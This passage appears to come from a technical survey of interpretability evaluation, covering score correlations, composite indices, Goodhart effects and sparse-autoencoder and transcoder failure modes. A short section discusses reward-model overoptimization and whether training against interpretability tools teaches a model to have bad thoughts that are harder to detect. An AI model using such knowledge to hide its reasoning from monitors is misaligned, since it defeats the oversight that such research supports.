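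Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, applied the same checks to interpretability scores. They measured the faithfulness of 100 neurons and 100 SAE latents from a small language model by altering each unit's activation and recording how much the model's output changed. They measured readability by the similarity in meaning among the words that most activate a unit, and among the words that the unit promotes in the output.

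| Comparison | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|
| Between faithfulness measures | about 0.5 on average |
| Between faithfulness and readability | 0.0 to 0.3 |
| Between input and output readability | below 0.15 |

One would expect this pattern if faithfulness and readability are separate properties, and it suggests that readability is itself more than one property. But the faithfulness measures agreed more when they altered activations in the same way, so some of the 0.5 comes from shared methods. They also measure something closer to importance than to faithfulness, since a latent with a tiny effect on the output would score low even if its description were exactly right.

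The SAE latents scored better than the neurons on average on every measure that Li and colleagues compared, even though the measures disagreed about individual units. In the same way, adults are taller than children and read better, but height barely predicts reading ability among adults. One number may be good enough for choosing between very different methods, but not for ranking the latents within a dictionary. The SAE benchmarks that Chanin audited also agreed more on very different SAEs than on similar ones, though noise could explain much of that difference.

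The rest of the evidence is more mixed. Fuzzing agreed with human judgments of monosemanticity better than detection did. Two counts of compactness ranked Zhang's vision models in opposite orders. Colin and colleagues' three measures agreed closely, but they shared much of their method.

Like BBQ, RAVEL mostly tracks loss recovered. RAVEL tests whether latents keep facts separate, so it should favor dictionaries that are both non-redundant and monosemantic. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* multiplied each dictionary's ranks on these two criteria, and the product's correlation with RAVEL was −0.45 for the smallest dictionaries and −0.19 for the largest.

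Whether averaging conflicting scores helps depends on why they disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* distinguishes three reasons: researchers may have competing ideas of the property being measured, they may fill in the details of a shared idea differently, or they may make different errors in measuring the same thing. Averaging can reduce measurement error, but in the other two cases it combines scores that measure different things.

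Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a denial score of 0.9. Keeping only the applicant's missed payments gives 0.6, and keeping only the high debt gives 0.3. Removing the missed payments lowers the score only to 0.8, because debt and low income together still produce a high score, while removing the debt lowers it to 0.6. Missed payments are the better explanation if the stated reason should be enough to produce the decision, but debt is better if removing the stated reason should change the decision, which is presumably what the applicant wants to know. Both measurements are exact, but we couldn't tell from their average how well a reason meets either standard.

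Nobody appears to have scored one set of dictionaries or circuits on all four properties, using at least two different kinds of method for each. *ConSim* (2025) comes fairly close, since it compares eleven measures of complexity or faithfulness with automated simulatability. Some important comparisons are also missing, such as whether people predict a model's outputs better from more monosemantic dictionaries, and whether transcoders with high automated interpretability scores reproduce the model's real intermediate steps. Researchers would first have to agree on which property each method measures. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) counts simulatability as a measure of faithfulness, while *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* contrasts it with internal faithfulness. A high correlation between simulatability and a circuit's faithfulness score would support the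 validity of these measures if both are meant to capture faithfulness, but would count against it if they are meant to capture different properties.

### A composite index

Suppose someone combines three scores anyway. Here are two hypothetical dictionaries, with every score between 0 and 1 and higher scores better:

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Monosemanticity | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Compactness | 0.4 | 0.5 |
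| Faithfulness | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Index with equal weights | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Index with weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

Equal weights favor B, and the other weights favor A. If monosemanticity has weight $w$ and the other two scores split the rest equally, A scores $0.45 + 0.45w$ and B scores $0.65 - 0.05w$, so A wins whenever $w$ is above 0.4. Equal weights are no more neutral than any others, because their effect depends on how the scores are scaled. A common way to put scores on the same scale is to set the worst dictionary in the comparison to 0 and the best to 1 on each measure. With only A and B, this gives A an average of 0.33 and B an average of 0.67. Adding a third dictionary with scores of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, which is no better than B on any measure, reverses the ranking by raising A's average to 0.77 while B's stays at 0.67.

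An average also lets a high score on one property make up for a low score on another. A dictionary with scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.0 would tie with B under equal weights, even though its explanations would be entirely unfaithful. Multiplying the scores would give this dictionary zero. Requiring a faithfulness score of at least 0.6 would rule out both this dictionary and A. Both fixes are reasonable, but both are choices about how much faithfulness matters.

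The alternative is to report the three scores as a profile and find the Pareto frontier. A dictionary is on the frontier if no other dictionary scores at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. A and B are both on the frontier, and the third dictionary isn't. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend this approach when virtues such as accuracy and simplicity conflict. If one dictionary is at least as good as another on every score and better on some, every index with positive weights ranks it higher, and it can be called "more interpretable" as far as those scores go. But this becomes rare as more scores are added. If $k$ scores were independent, one of two dictionaries would score higher on all of them with probability $2^{1-k}$, or 25 percent for three scores and under 1 percent for eight.

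A good reply from the one-quantity side is that people have to choose. An engineer who picks A over B has acted as if monosemanticity had a weight above 0.4 (with the rest split equally), whether or not anyone wrote the weight down. Stating the weight at least lets others criticize it. Tradeoffs between the scores don't rule out a single number either, since a buyer can compare cars by total cost even if the cheaper ones use more fuel. Guo and colleagues' approach can supply the weights for a specified task, and description length can supply them for compressing a specified set of data. With either, one can say which of A and B is better, and by how much. If the engineer's colleague has a different task, the answer may be different, and then no single index would be right for both of them.

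## Why a score changes meaning once it is optimized

Once researchers settle on a score, they usually try to raise it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Taken literally, this is too strong, because how much worse a measure becomes depends on its errors and on how people optimize it.

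There are two main ways to optimize a score. In selection, a team trains many dictionaries normally and keeps the one that scores best. In training, the team adds the score to the loss, and gradient descent adjusts the dictionary to improve it. Every SAE with a sparsity penalty is already trained this way. A field can also select without meaning to. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) points out that a score may be valid for the systems researchers first checked it on, but not for later systems built to raise it.

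### Picking the best of many

Suppose the measured score $M$ is the true quality $G$ plus an error $X$. If $G$ and $X$ are independent, normally distributed and have mean 0, the expected quality of a candidate with score $m$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = m \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(G) + \operatorname{Var}(X)}.$$

With equal variances this is $m/2$. Let both standard deviations be 1, so that $M$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. The best of 1,000 candidates is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so its score is about 4.6 and its expected quality is about 2.3. The score is twice the expected gain, but the chosen candidate is still much better than average. With a million candidates, the winner's score would be about 6.9 and its expected quality about 3.4.

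*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this regressional Goodhart and compares it to drafting basketball players on height alone. It is the easiest kind to correct, since anyone who knows the two variances can shrink the score accordingly. Scoring the winner again will also reveal the error if it comes from chance variation in a judge's answers, because the second score will be about 2.3. But if the error is a lasting flaw, such as a judge's preference for latents that respond to single words, the second score will be 4.6 again.

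The score also becomes less informative among the highest-scoring candidates. In this example, $M$ and $G$ have a correlation of 0.71 overall but only 0.25 among the top 0.1 percent, whose scores are similar. Quality still rises with the score, so a falling correlation doesn't prove that optimization is doing harm.

### When a few errors are very large

Huge errors almost never happen under a normal distribution, but under a heavy-tailed one they are rare but not negligible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that heavy-tailed errors can reverse the relation between score and quality among the top candidates. In one of their cases, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. For example, suppose every error is at least 0.1 and the chance that it exceeds $x$ is $(0.1/x)^{2.5}$.

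| Minimum score | Share of candidates that reach it (%) | Their average quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 6.5 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.0075 | 0.55 |

Moderate selection works very well here, but extreme selection is barely better than choosing at random. A score of 2 requires a large error, so it is weak evidence of quality. Among the candidates that reach 2, the worse ones even have a higher average score, 3.27 compared with 2.73 for the better ones. This is because a candidate with a quality of 0.1 needs an error of at least 1.9 to reach 2, while one with a quality of 0.9 needs an error of at least 1.1. Under this power law, errors above a threshold exceed it by two-thirds of the threshold on average, so the candidates that need larger errors also overshoot 2 by more.

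Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort such results by what happens to quality as selection becomes more and more extreme:

| Case | What happens to quality | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reaches its maximum, and the score stays informative | Quality has heavier tails than the error |
| Benign | Reaches its maximum, although the correlation fades to zero | Both are normal, and quality varies more than the error |
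| Weak | Stays below its maximum | The error has heavy tails and is independent of quality |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | The largest errors belong to the worst candidates |

The power-law example is weak by this definition because quality falls back only to its average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang called it strong because of the negative correlation.

The strong case can occur without heavy tails. Suppose one dictionary in 100 is useless, with latents that respond only to single words, but a judge gives every such dictionary a perfect score. The judge scores all other dictionaries accurately. The highest-scoring of ten dictionaries is then useless about 10 percent of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 is almost certainly useless.

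Which case applies to a real score is an empirical question. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined two reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too, although Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent of quality. Interpretability scores probably vary in how heavy their tails are. Balanced accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot have heavy tails. The ratio that Miller and colleagues calculated for single sentences has no such limit. A search for the circuit with the highest average ratio would therefore mostly fit the few sentences on which the full model barely prefers either name.

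### Training on the score

Picking the best of $n$ candidates can only turn up errors that ordinary training happens to produce, and it makes any given outcome at most $n$ times as likely. If one dictionary in a billion has a flaw that inflates its score, a team that picks the best of 1,000 will pick such a dictionary at most one time in a million.

Gradient training has no such limit. The direction in which it changes the network's parameters $\theta$ is

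$$\nabla_\theta M = \nabla_\theta G + \nabla_\theta X,$$

so if some small change would increase the error, training makes that change and keeps making it. In this way it can create errors that no ordinarily trained candidate has. Olah gives a small example in which a transcoder had to imitate a function that treats no input specially. When one input made up 5 percent of the data and training also rewarded sparsity, the transcoder developed a latent for that one input. Such latents need both the repetition and the sparsity penalty, so a researcher who chose among transcoders trained without the penalty would not have found one.

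A point of score gained through training can reflect as much real improvement as a point gained through selection. Suppose a score is the sum of ten independent properties that vary equally, and only one of them matters. The best of 1,000 candidates scores about 10, and the property that matters contributes 1 of those points. Gradient ascent raises all ten properties equally, so when the score reaches 10, that property has also contributed 1. But training can easily continue to 20, which selection would need billions of candidates to reach, and then to scores at which the properties may no longer behave as they did among ordinary candidates.

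*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared two ways of optimizing a language model's answers, picking the best of up to 60,000 and reinforcement learning. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment, and both methods optimized for the score of a smaller proxy model trained to imitate it. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. Normally distributed noise cannot explain the fall, because with such noise expected quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers unlike any that the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

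At equal proxy scores, the two methods gave fairly similar gold scores. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold, but its gold score reached a higher peak. This is evidence against the idea that training is always worse than selection, though the proxies were reward models, not interpretability scores.

Optimizing an imperfect measure does not always reduce quality. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimized imperfect rewards in many small simulated environments, and the true reward rose and then dropped in only 19.3 percent of cases. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, but it shows that an imperfect proxy is often safe to optimize.

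People disagree about what this implies for training a model on what interpretability tools find inside it. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes a 2022 warning by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argues that penalizing detected bad thoughts partly trains the model to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* replies that whether training on internals is worse than training on behavior depends on facts nobody knows yet. Yudkowsky is right that the gradient can contain a component that makes bad thoughts harder to detect, but we can't tell from his argument how large it is compared with the component that makes the thoughts better.

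### Disguised complexity

Suppose a model's compactness score improves and the model performs as well as before. The model may have found a simpler way to do the task. Or it may contain disguised complexity, which is complexity that remains in a model or explanation but has moved where the optimized score does not count it. There are at least six places it can go:

- Small activations: a rating based on a unit's strongest activations leaves out whatever the weak ones represent.
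- The unexplained remainder: the part of a layer's activity that a dictionary fails to reconstruct can still affect the output, but L0 does not count it.
- Latents that duplicate a direction: if several latents add nearly the same direction in different contexts, few are active at once but a reader has more of them to learn.
- Rescaling steps: a later step can enlarge values that were small enough to avoid a penalty.
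- Inputs outside the test set: a model can behave simply on the inputs used for scoring and differently on others.
- The numerical values of named concepts: whether a bird has wings takes one bit, but an 8-bit value for "wings" has room for seven more bits about something else.

Several of these can occur together. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found signs that an architecture designed to give neurons clearer meanings also hid other features in small activations, which a rescaling step then restored. They later became more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations, at least when someone has optimized those activations to be clear. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raised one faithfulness score from 0.18 to 0.89 by deliberately using inputs outside the normal range, without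 changing the model's predictions or explanations on ordinary text.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that sparsity penalties can favor replacing a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that gives the same outputs. The replacement looks simpler, but the model still carries out the original steps.

### Telling a Goodhart effect from other problems

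A disappointing result after optimization can have causes other than a Goodhart effect. The score may have been poor from the start, or it may be accurate while some other property gets worse. Telling these cases apart requires a second measure of the same property that works by a different method. For example, a team that optimizes fuzzing scores as a measure of monosemanticity could use intruder detection by people as the second measure. The comparison also requires models trained at several strengths of optimization, including none, with several random starts at each strength.

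| | Score and second measure in untuned models | Second measure as the score rises | Other properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodhart effect | Agree | Levels off or falls | May or may not change |
| Ordinary trade-off | Agree | Keeps rising | Get worse |
| Poor score | Do not agree | Shows no consistent change | May or may not change |

A second measure used to check an optimized one can have the same flaws. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) searched directly for explanations that scored well on its chosen measures, then tested them on four others. The explanations were competitive on all but one, where random explanations did best. This is good evidence that optimizing a score doesn't always make it worthless. But all the measures rest on the principle that changing important features should greatly affect the prediction, so their agreement doesn't rule out an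 error in that principle.

An apparent trade-off can also come from a fault in one of the scores. The trade-off between low L0 and accurate reconstruction may be an example. *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* argues from a toy model that this trade-off is misleading when L0 is below the number of features that are actually active. In that range, more monosemantic SAEs have a higher reconstruction error than SAEs that mix features. Someone who compared SAEs by their error at a fixed, low L0 would choose the ones that mix features, and might attribute the result to the trade-off.

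Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimization becomes harmful. If so, researchers have to watch for it during training. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies models for legal reasoning, tracks the running correlation between the proxy and the true reward and treats a drift toward zero as a warning. As the normal example showed, this drift can be a false alarm. The paper's other indicator uses the first tenth of training to set an expected ratio between the gains in the two rewards, and it rises when the proxy gains more than that ratio predicts. This measures the problem more directly, but it assumes that the proxy was sound at the start of training.

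Researchers can test for disguised complexity more directly by removing whatever may contain it. They can set small activations to zero, delete the unexplained remainder or round the values of named concepts, then measure how much the model's performance drops. They also need to make the same change to a model that was not optimized for the score, because weak activations contribute to performance in ordinary networks too. Only a larger drop in the optimized model suggests that training moved complexity into what was removed.

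## What sparsity penalties do to learned dictionaries

A sparsity penalty rewards an SAE for having few active latents, in the hope that each latent will stand for one concept. Researchers can test this by generating activations from features they have chosen themselves. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used four features that occurred independently of each other, and an SAE with four latents recovered all four perfectly. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) got the same result with 50 correlated features when they set L0 to the true number of active features. *Sparse Transformer* reports a looser match in a more realistic setting, a transformer whose true feature directions are known. The average cosine similarity between learned and true directions was 0.709 for transcoders and 0.465 for SAEs, where 1 would be a perfect match.

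A sparsity penalty can find real features, but it becomes unreliable when one concept implies another, when the penalty is too strong, or when a shortcut uses fewer latents than the model's own method.

### Absorption

Suppose 10 percent of tokens are about animals and 1 percent are about elephants. Every elephant is an animal, so the activations on an elephant token contain both an "animal" direction and an "elephant" direction. An SAE with a latent for each can rebuild them in two ways:

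| | Animal latent is active on | Elephant latent adds | Mean L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | All animals | "Elephant" | 0.11 |
| Absorbed | All animals except elephants | "Elephant" and "animal" | 0.10 |

Both versions reconstruct every token perfectly, and the absorbed one has a lower L0. Its animal latent no longer fires on elephants, which make up a tenth of the animals.

Training can get there gradually. Suppose that on elephant tokens the animal latent is active at $1-\delta$ instead of 1, and the elephant latent supplies the missing $\delta$ of the "animal" direction. If both features have length 1 and each latent's direction must too, the two activations add up to

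$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. A penalty on total activation therefore rewards even slight absorption, and keeps rewarding more of it until the animal latent is silent on elephants.

Chanin and colleagues produced this pattern by making one of their four features occur only when a more general one did. The SAE absorbed the general feature into the latent for the specific one but still recovered the two independent features.

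They then looked for absorption in language models, using prompts that ask for the first letter of a word. One latent in a Gemma Scope SAE looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it does not activate on "short"; a latent for the word "short" activates instead. The model can still spell "short", and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on labeled activations) detects the S in its activations. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth of the S latent's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S". Ablating the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than ablating any other latent. When they first removed the S component from the latent's direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

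To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues find the latents that best detect each letter, then collect the words where none of these latents activates but the probe is right. They ablate each of the other latents on those words. A word counts as absorbed if ablating one latent changes the model's preference for the right letter by at least 1.0 more than ablating any other, and that latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe gets right.

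Every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, showed some absorption, and the rate rose with sparsity and dictionary width. The thresholds were chosen by inspecting examples, but the measure probably underestimates absorption because it misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent is weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later position in the text.

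Absorption differs from ordinary feature splitting, in which a dictionary might have one latent for capital L and another for lowercase l. A reader can find both latents and use them together. With absorption, the S latent looks complete, and someone using it to detect words that start with S would discover that it misses "short" only by testing that word.

Absorption barely lowers automated interpretability scores. Given the description "animals", a perfect judge would be right about every token on which the absorbed animal latent is active. It would be wrong only about elephants, which make up 1.1 percent of the tokens on which the latent is inactive. The judge's balanced accuracy would be 99.5 percent.

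Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for something nearly opposite, a dictionary that keeps a shared direction for fruit and drops the latents for apples, bananas and pears. Suppose $k$ fruits are active at once, each adds the shared direction plus its own direction of length $\alpha$, and each active latent costs $\lambda$. Separate latents cost $\lambda k$ and leave no error. A single fruit latent costs $\lambda$ and leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it is at least as cheap when

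$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

The threshold is $2\alpha^2$ with two active fruits and $1.25\alpha^2$ with five. With only one, the shared latent never gives a lower penalty. This limits how much the formula can explain, since few words refer to several fruits at once.

SAEs trained on synthetic data switched near the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In Pythia-160M, Zhang and colleagues measured whether decoder directions (the directions that latents add) lie closer to a category or to its members. On held-out word families, the measure correlated with a proxy for the threshold at −0.605 in one layer and −0.914 in another. They developed it after finding that their preregistered measure depended mainly on family size, so I would treat the correlations as suggestive.

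### Setting L0 too low

Nobody knows how many features are active in a language model on a typical token, so researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value and that most public SAEs have an L0 below it.

The smallest experiment used five features, with two active on average. It started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. One feature tended to occur together with the other four, and the latents for those four each picked up some of its direction. When the data was changed so that this feature tended to occur without the others, their latents picked up some of the opposite direction instead. In a language model, the latent for French poetry might contain a little of the opposite of the Harry Potter direction, only because the two rarely occur together.

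Mixing features reduces the reconstruction error. With 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features limited to the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training will move away from it.

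Too high an L0 also causes mixing, but it did less damage. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, whereas at 5 every latent was affected. Lowering L0 to 11 during training repaired an SAE whose L0 had started too high, but raising it did not fully repair one whose L0 had started too low.

Latents that mix the same features point in similar directions, which suggests choosing the L0 that minimizes the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. This test needs no labels, and in the synthetic data it gave the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and sparse probing also performed best near that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

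The test is better at ruling out very low L0 values than at finding the best one, because some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range. There may not be a single best value, because at an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed.

An L0 of 200 is above the 50 to 150 that Karvonen and colleagues suggest as a compromise. Their range takes into account that automated interpretability scores are best at low L0. If low L0 corrupts latents, giving it the best scores is a flaw in the automated measure. The evidence from real models isn't strong enough to be sure, because it comes mostly from sparse probing, which has its own limitations.

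### What Matryoshka SAEs change

Matryoshka SAEs, which scored best on five of SAEBench's eight measures, attack absorption by changing the loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries:

$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents. In their main experiment the sizes in $\mathcal{M}$ ran from 2,048 to 65,536.

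Suppose the smallest dictionary has the animal latent but not the elephant latent. On an elephant token it can reconstruct only the "animal" direction, which leaves a squared error of 1. If the animal latent does not fire on elephants, the error is 2. In an ordinary SAE, this failure to fire adds no error, because the elephant latent is always available to reconstruct the "animal" direction as well.

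With the change, the absorption rate on first letters was 0.05 at an L0 of 40, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs. The change also reduced accuracy slightly (70 percent of the variation explained instead of 72) and increased training time by about 50 percent.

Bussmann and colleagues also give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the latent for female words did not respond to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a separate Lily latent, but its general latent still responded to "Lily". On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs had about the same automated interpretability scores, which apparently did not reflect a tenfold difference in absorption.

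However, the smallest nested dictionary is a narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs have a different problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features to reduce its error. In one of their examples, an SAE has a single latent. Thirty percent of inputs contain only the general feature, and 10 percent contain the general and the specific feature together. If the latent's direction is at an angle $\theta$ from the general feature toward the specific one, the expected error is

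$$0.3\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

A pure "animal" latent, with $\theta = 0$, has an error of 0.100. The error is lowest, about 0.070, at 17 degrees, where the latent is roughly three parts "animal" to one part "elephant". No sparsity penalty is involved, and adding one does not help, because the mixed latent is active on the same inputs as the pure one.

To look for hedging in Gemma 2 2B, the researchers added latents to a trained SAE and checked whether the existing latents lost some of the new latents' directions. A single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents learned to respond to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that changed most was for the "rel" attribute, which web pages use to link style sheets. Hedging decreased with width but was still present at 65,536 latents.

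Absorption gives the animal latent a negative response to elephants, and hedging gives it a positive one, so the two can partly cancel. *Feature Hedging* proposes reducing the weight of the smaller dictionaries in the loss. In a synthetic example with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect SAE. In Gemma, giving each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved sparse probing, splitting and TPP over both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs. SCR improved with higher weights, which the researchers could not explain. Chanin's later audit found both SCR and TPP unreliable, so the sparse probing result is the better evidence. One set of weights can't balance the two effects for every pair of features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also treats the Matryoshka design as an improvement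 that leaves some problems unsolved.

### Sharding and dominant latents

A dictionary can also lower L0 by having several latents for the same thing, each active in a different context. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* calls this feature sharding. For example, an SAE might have one latent for color near words about women and another for color at the start of a sentence. Only one is active at a time, so L0 stays low, and none of them is dead. But an explanation that names one of these latents attributes the model's output to color in a particular context, when the model may have used only the color.

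The paper's example comes from an SAE with 65,000 latents for Pythia-160M. One latent is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but their encoder directions, which determine when they are active, have a similarity of only 0.21. In a sample of text, the first was active 316 times, the second 57 times, and both together only 7 times.

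To see whether the two latents do the same thing, the researchers added each latent's direction at equal strength in 18 prompts where neither latent was active. The first raised the model's score for "aim" as the next word by 0.556 on average, and the second raised it by 0.611. Their overall effects had a cosine similarity of 0.943. The pair raised the score by 0.472 more than control pairs whose directions were less alike.

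This is good evidence that the two directions have similar effects in those prompts, but calling them one concept is a judgment. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared "determiner" part and an unshared part. A similarity of 0.74 then means that the unshared part accounts for about a quarter of each direction's squared length. The SAE may have correctly separated two kinds of determiner but failed to give the shared part a latent, which would be closer to feature splitting than to one concept in two pieces.

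Sharding also accounts for only some of the near-duplicates. Among pairs of latents with similar decoder directions, 21.5 percent were active in largely separate places. In another 15.3 percent, one latent was active mostly where the other was, which is consistent with absorption.

Near-duplicates are more common among dominant latents, the ones that supply most of the activation. In the median SAE, latents in the top quarter by dominance had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent. Their share of the activation usually grew as L0 fell.

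This can happen in a simple way. Suppose ten latents are active on every token, and all active latents have the same strength. At an L0 of 500, the ten supply 2 percent of the activation. If a stronger penalty removes 450 of the other active latents, L0 falls to 50 and the same ten supply 20 percent, though they are no easier to understand. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* does not establish how much of the gain in sparsity comes from this and how much from splitting activations into finer concepts, because its correlations are compatible with either.

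### Memorizing a repeated input

The side effects so far concern how a dictionary describes activations, but the penalty can also lead a transcoder to use a different mechanism from the model's. In Olah's example of a repeated input, the transcoder imitates a layer that computes the absolute value of each number in its input:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs finds this solution, with one latent for each of the two terms. But suppose 5 percent of the training inputs are the same point $p$, which is 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The true solution needs three active latents on $p$. A latent that recognizes $p$ as a whole and outputs all three ones,

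$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(w\, p \cdot x - b),$$

needs only one, which lowers the average L0 by 0.1. The transcoder learned such a latent, which has no counterpart in the layer, and the latents for the first three positions changed so that they were silent on $p$.

The output on $p$ is correct, so one has to look at nearby inputs to see the error. With $w = 1$ and $b = 2$, lowering the first input from 1 to 0.9 lowers only the first output of the real layer, but it lowers all three outputs of the memorizing latent to 0.9.

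Olah therefore suggests comparing Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian $J$ is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Jacobian matching adds this penalty to the transcoder's loss:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2,$$

the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. For the first three positions at $p$, the real layer's table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The memorizing latent's table has nine ones, so the penalty is 6. Choosing a different $w$ can reduce it to 2 but no further, because a single latent cannot make three outputs depend on three inputs separately.

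Computing the full tables would take a lot of compute in a large model. Multiplying both by the same random vector and comparing the results is enough, because this gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. In the toy model this removed the memorizing latent, but the latents for the three positions were still slightly wrong.

Training can exploit the remedy by giving a transcoder latents with large weights and very negative biases. Such latents are barely active, so they add little to a penalty on total activation, but they can change the Jacobian a lot. A penalty closer to counting active latents favors them less.

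A perfect match to the model's Jacobian may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other things, its Jacobian will show one strong effect for that feature and up to nine weak ones for the others. A transcoder that reproduced the weak effects would be copying interference from superposition. Olah expects this to matter in real models, so the match should be closer but not complete, and there is no rule yet for when to stop. He presents all of this as preliminary.

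Real transcoders leave room for improvement. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how well the Jacobians of six Gemma 3 transcoders line up with those of the real layers. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than the layer itself with only some of its neurons kept active. Most of the transcoders' agreement came from latents that closely resemble single neurons, and little came from the other latents, which are the reason for training a transcoder. The comparison covers only first-order effects, but Jacobian matching is meant to close this kind of gap.

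### Skipped steps in cross-layer transcoders

An ordinary transcoder replaces one layer at a time, which limits how far its method can stray from the model's. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom, because a latent that reads from an early layer can write to the outputs of all later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests what this freedom does in a model with known steps. The model has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and decides whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer checks the two pairs:

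$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, then $e = 1$. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, $e$ and $f$ are both 0. The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

With enough sparsity pressure, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly using eight working latents, all in the first layer. Four each activated on one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote the outputs of both layers directly. The other four handled cases in which a pair matches. Cutting the connection between the model's real layers breaks the model, so its second step is real, but a reader of the transcoder would conclude that the model looks up the answer in one step. Transcoders trained for each layer separately kept both steps.

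The researchers blame the loss, which adds little or no penalty when an active latent writes to more layers. Some cross-layer transcoders limit only the number of active latents, so writing to extra layers adds no penalty. Others also penalize the length of everything a latent writes, joined into one long vector. The penalty for one latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers is then $\sqrt{9} = 3$, while the total for nine separate latents, one per layer, would be 9.

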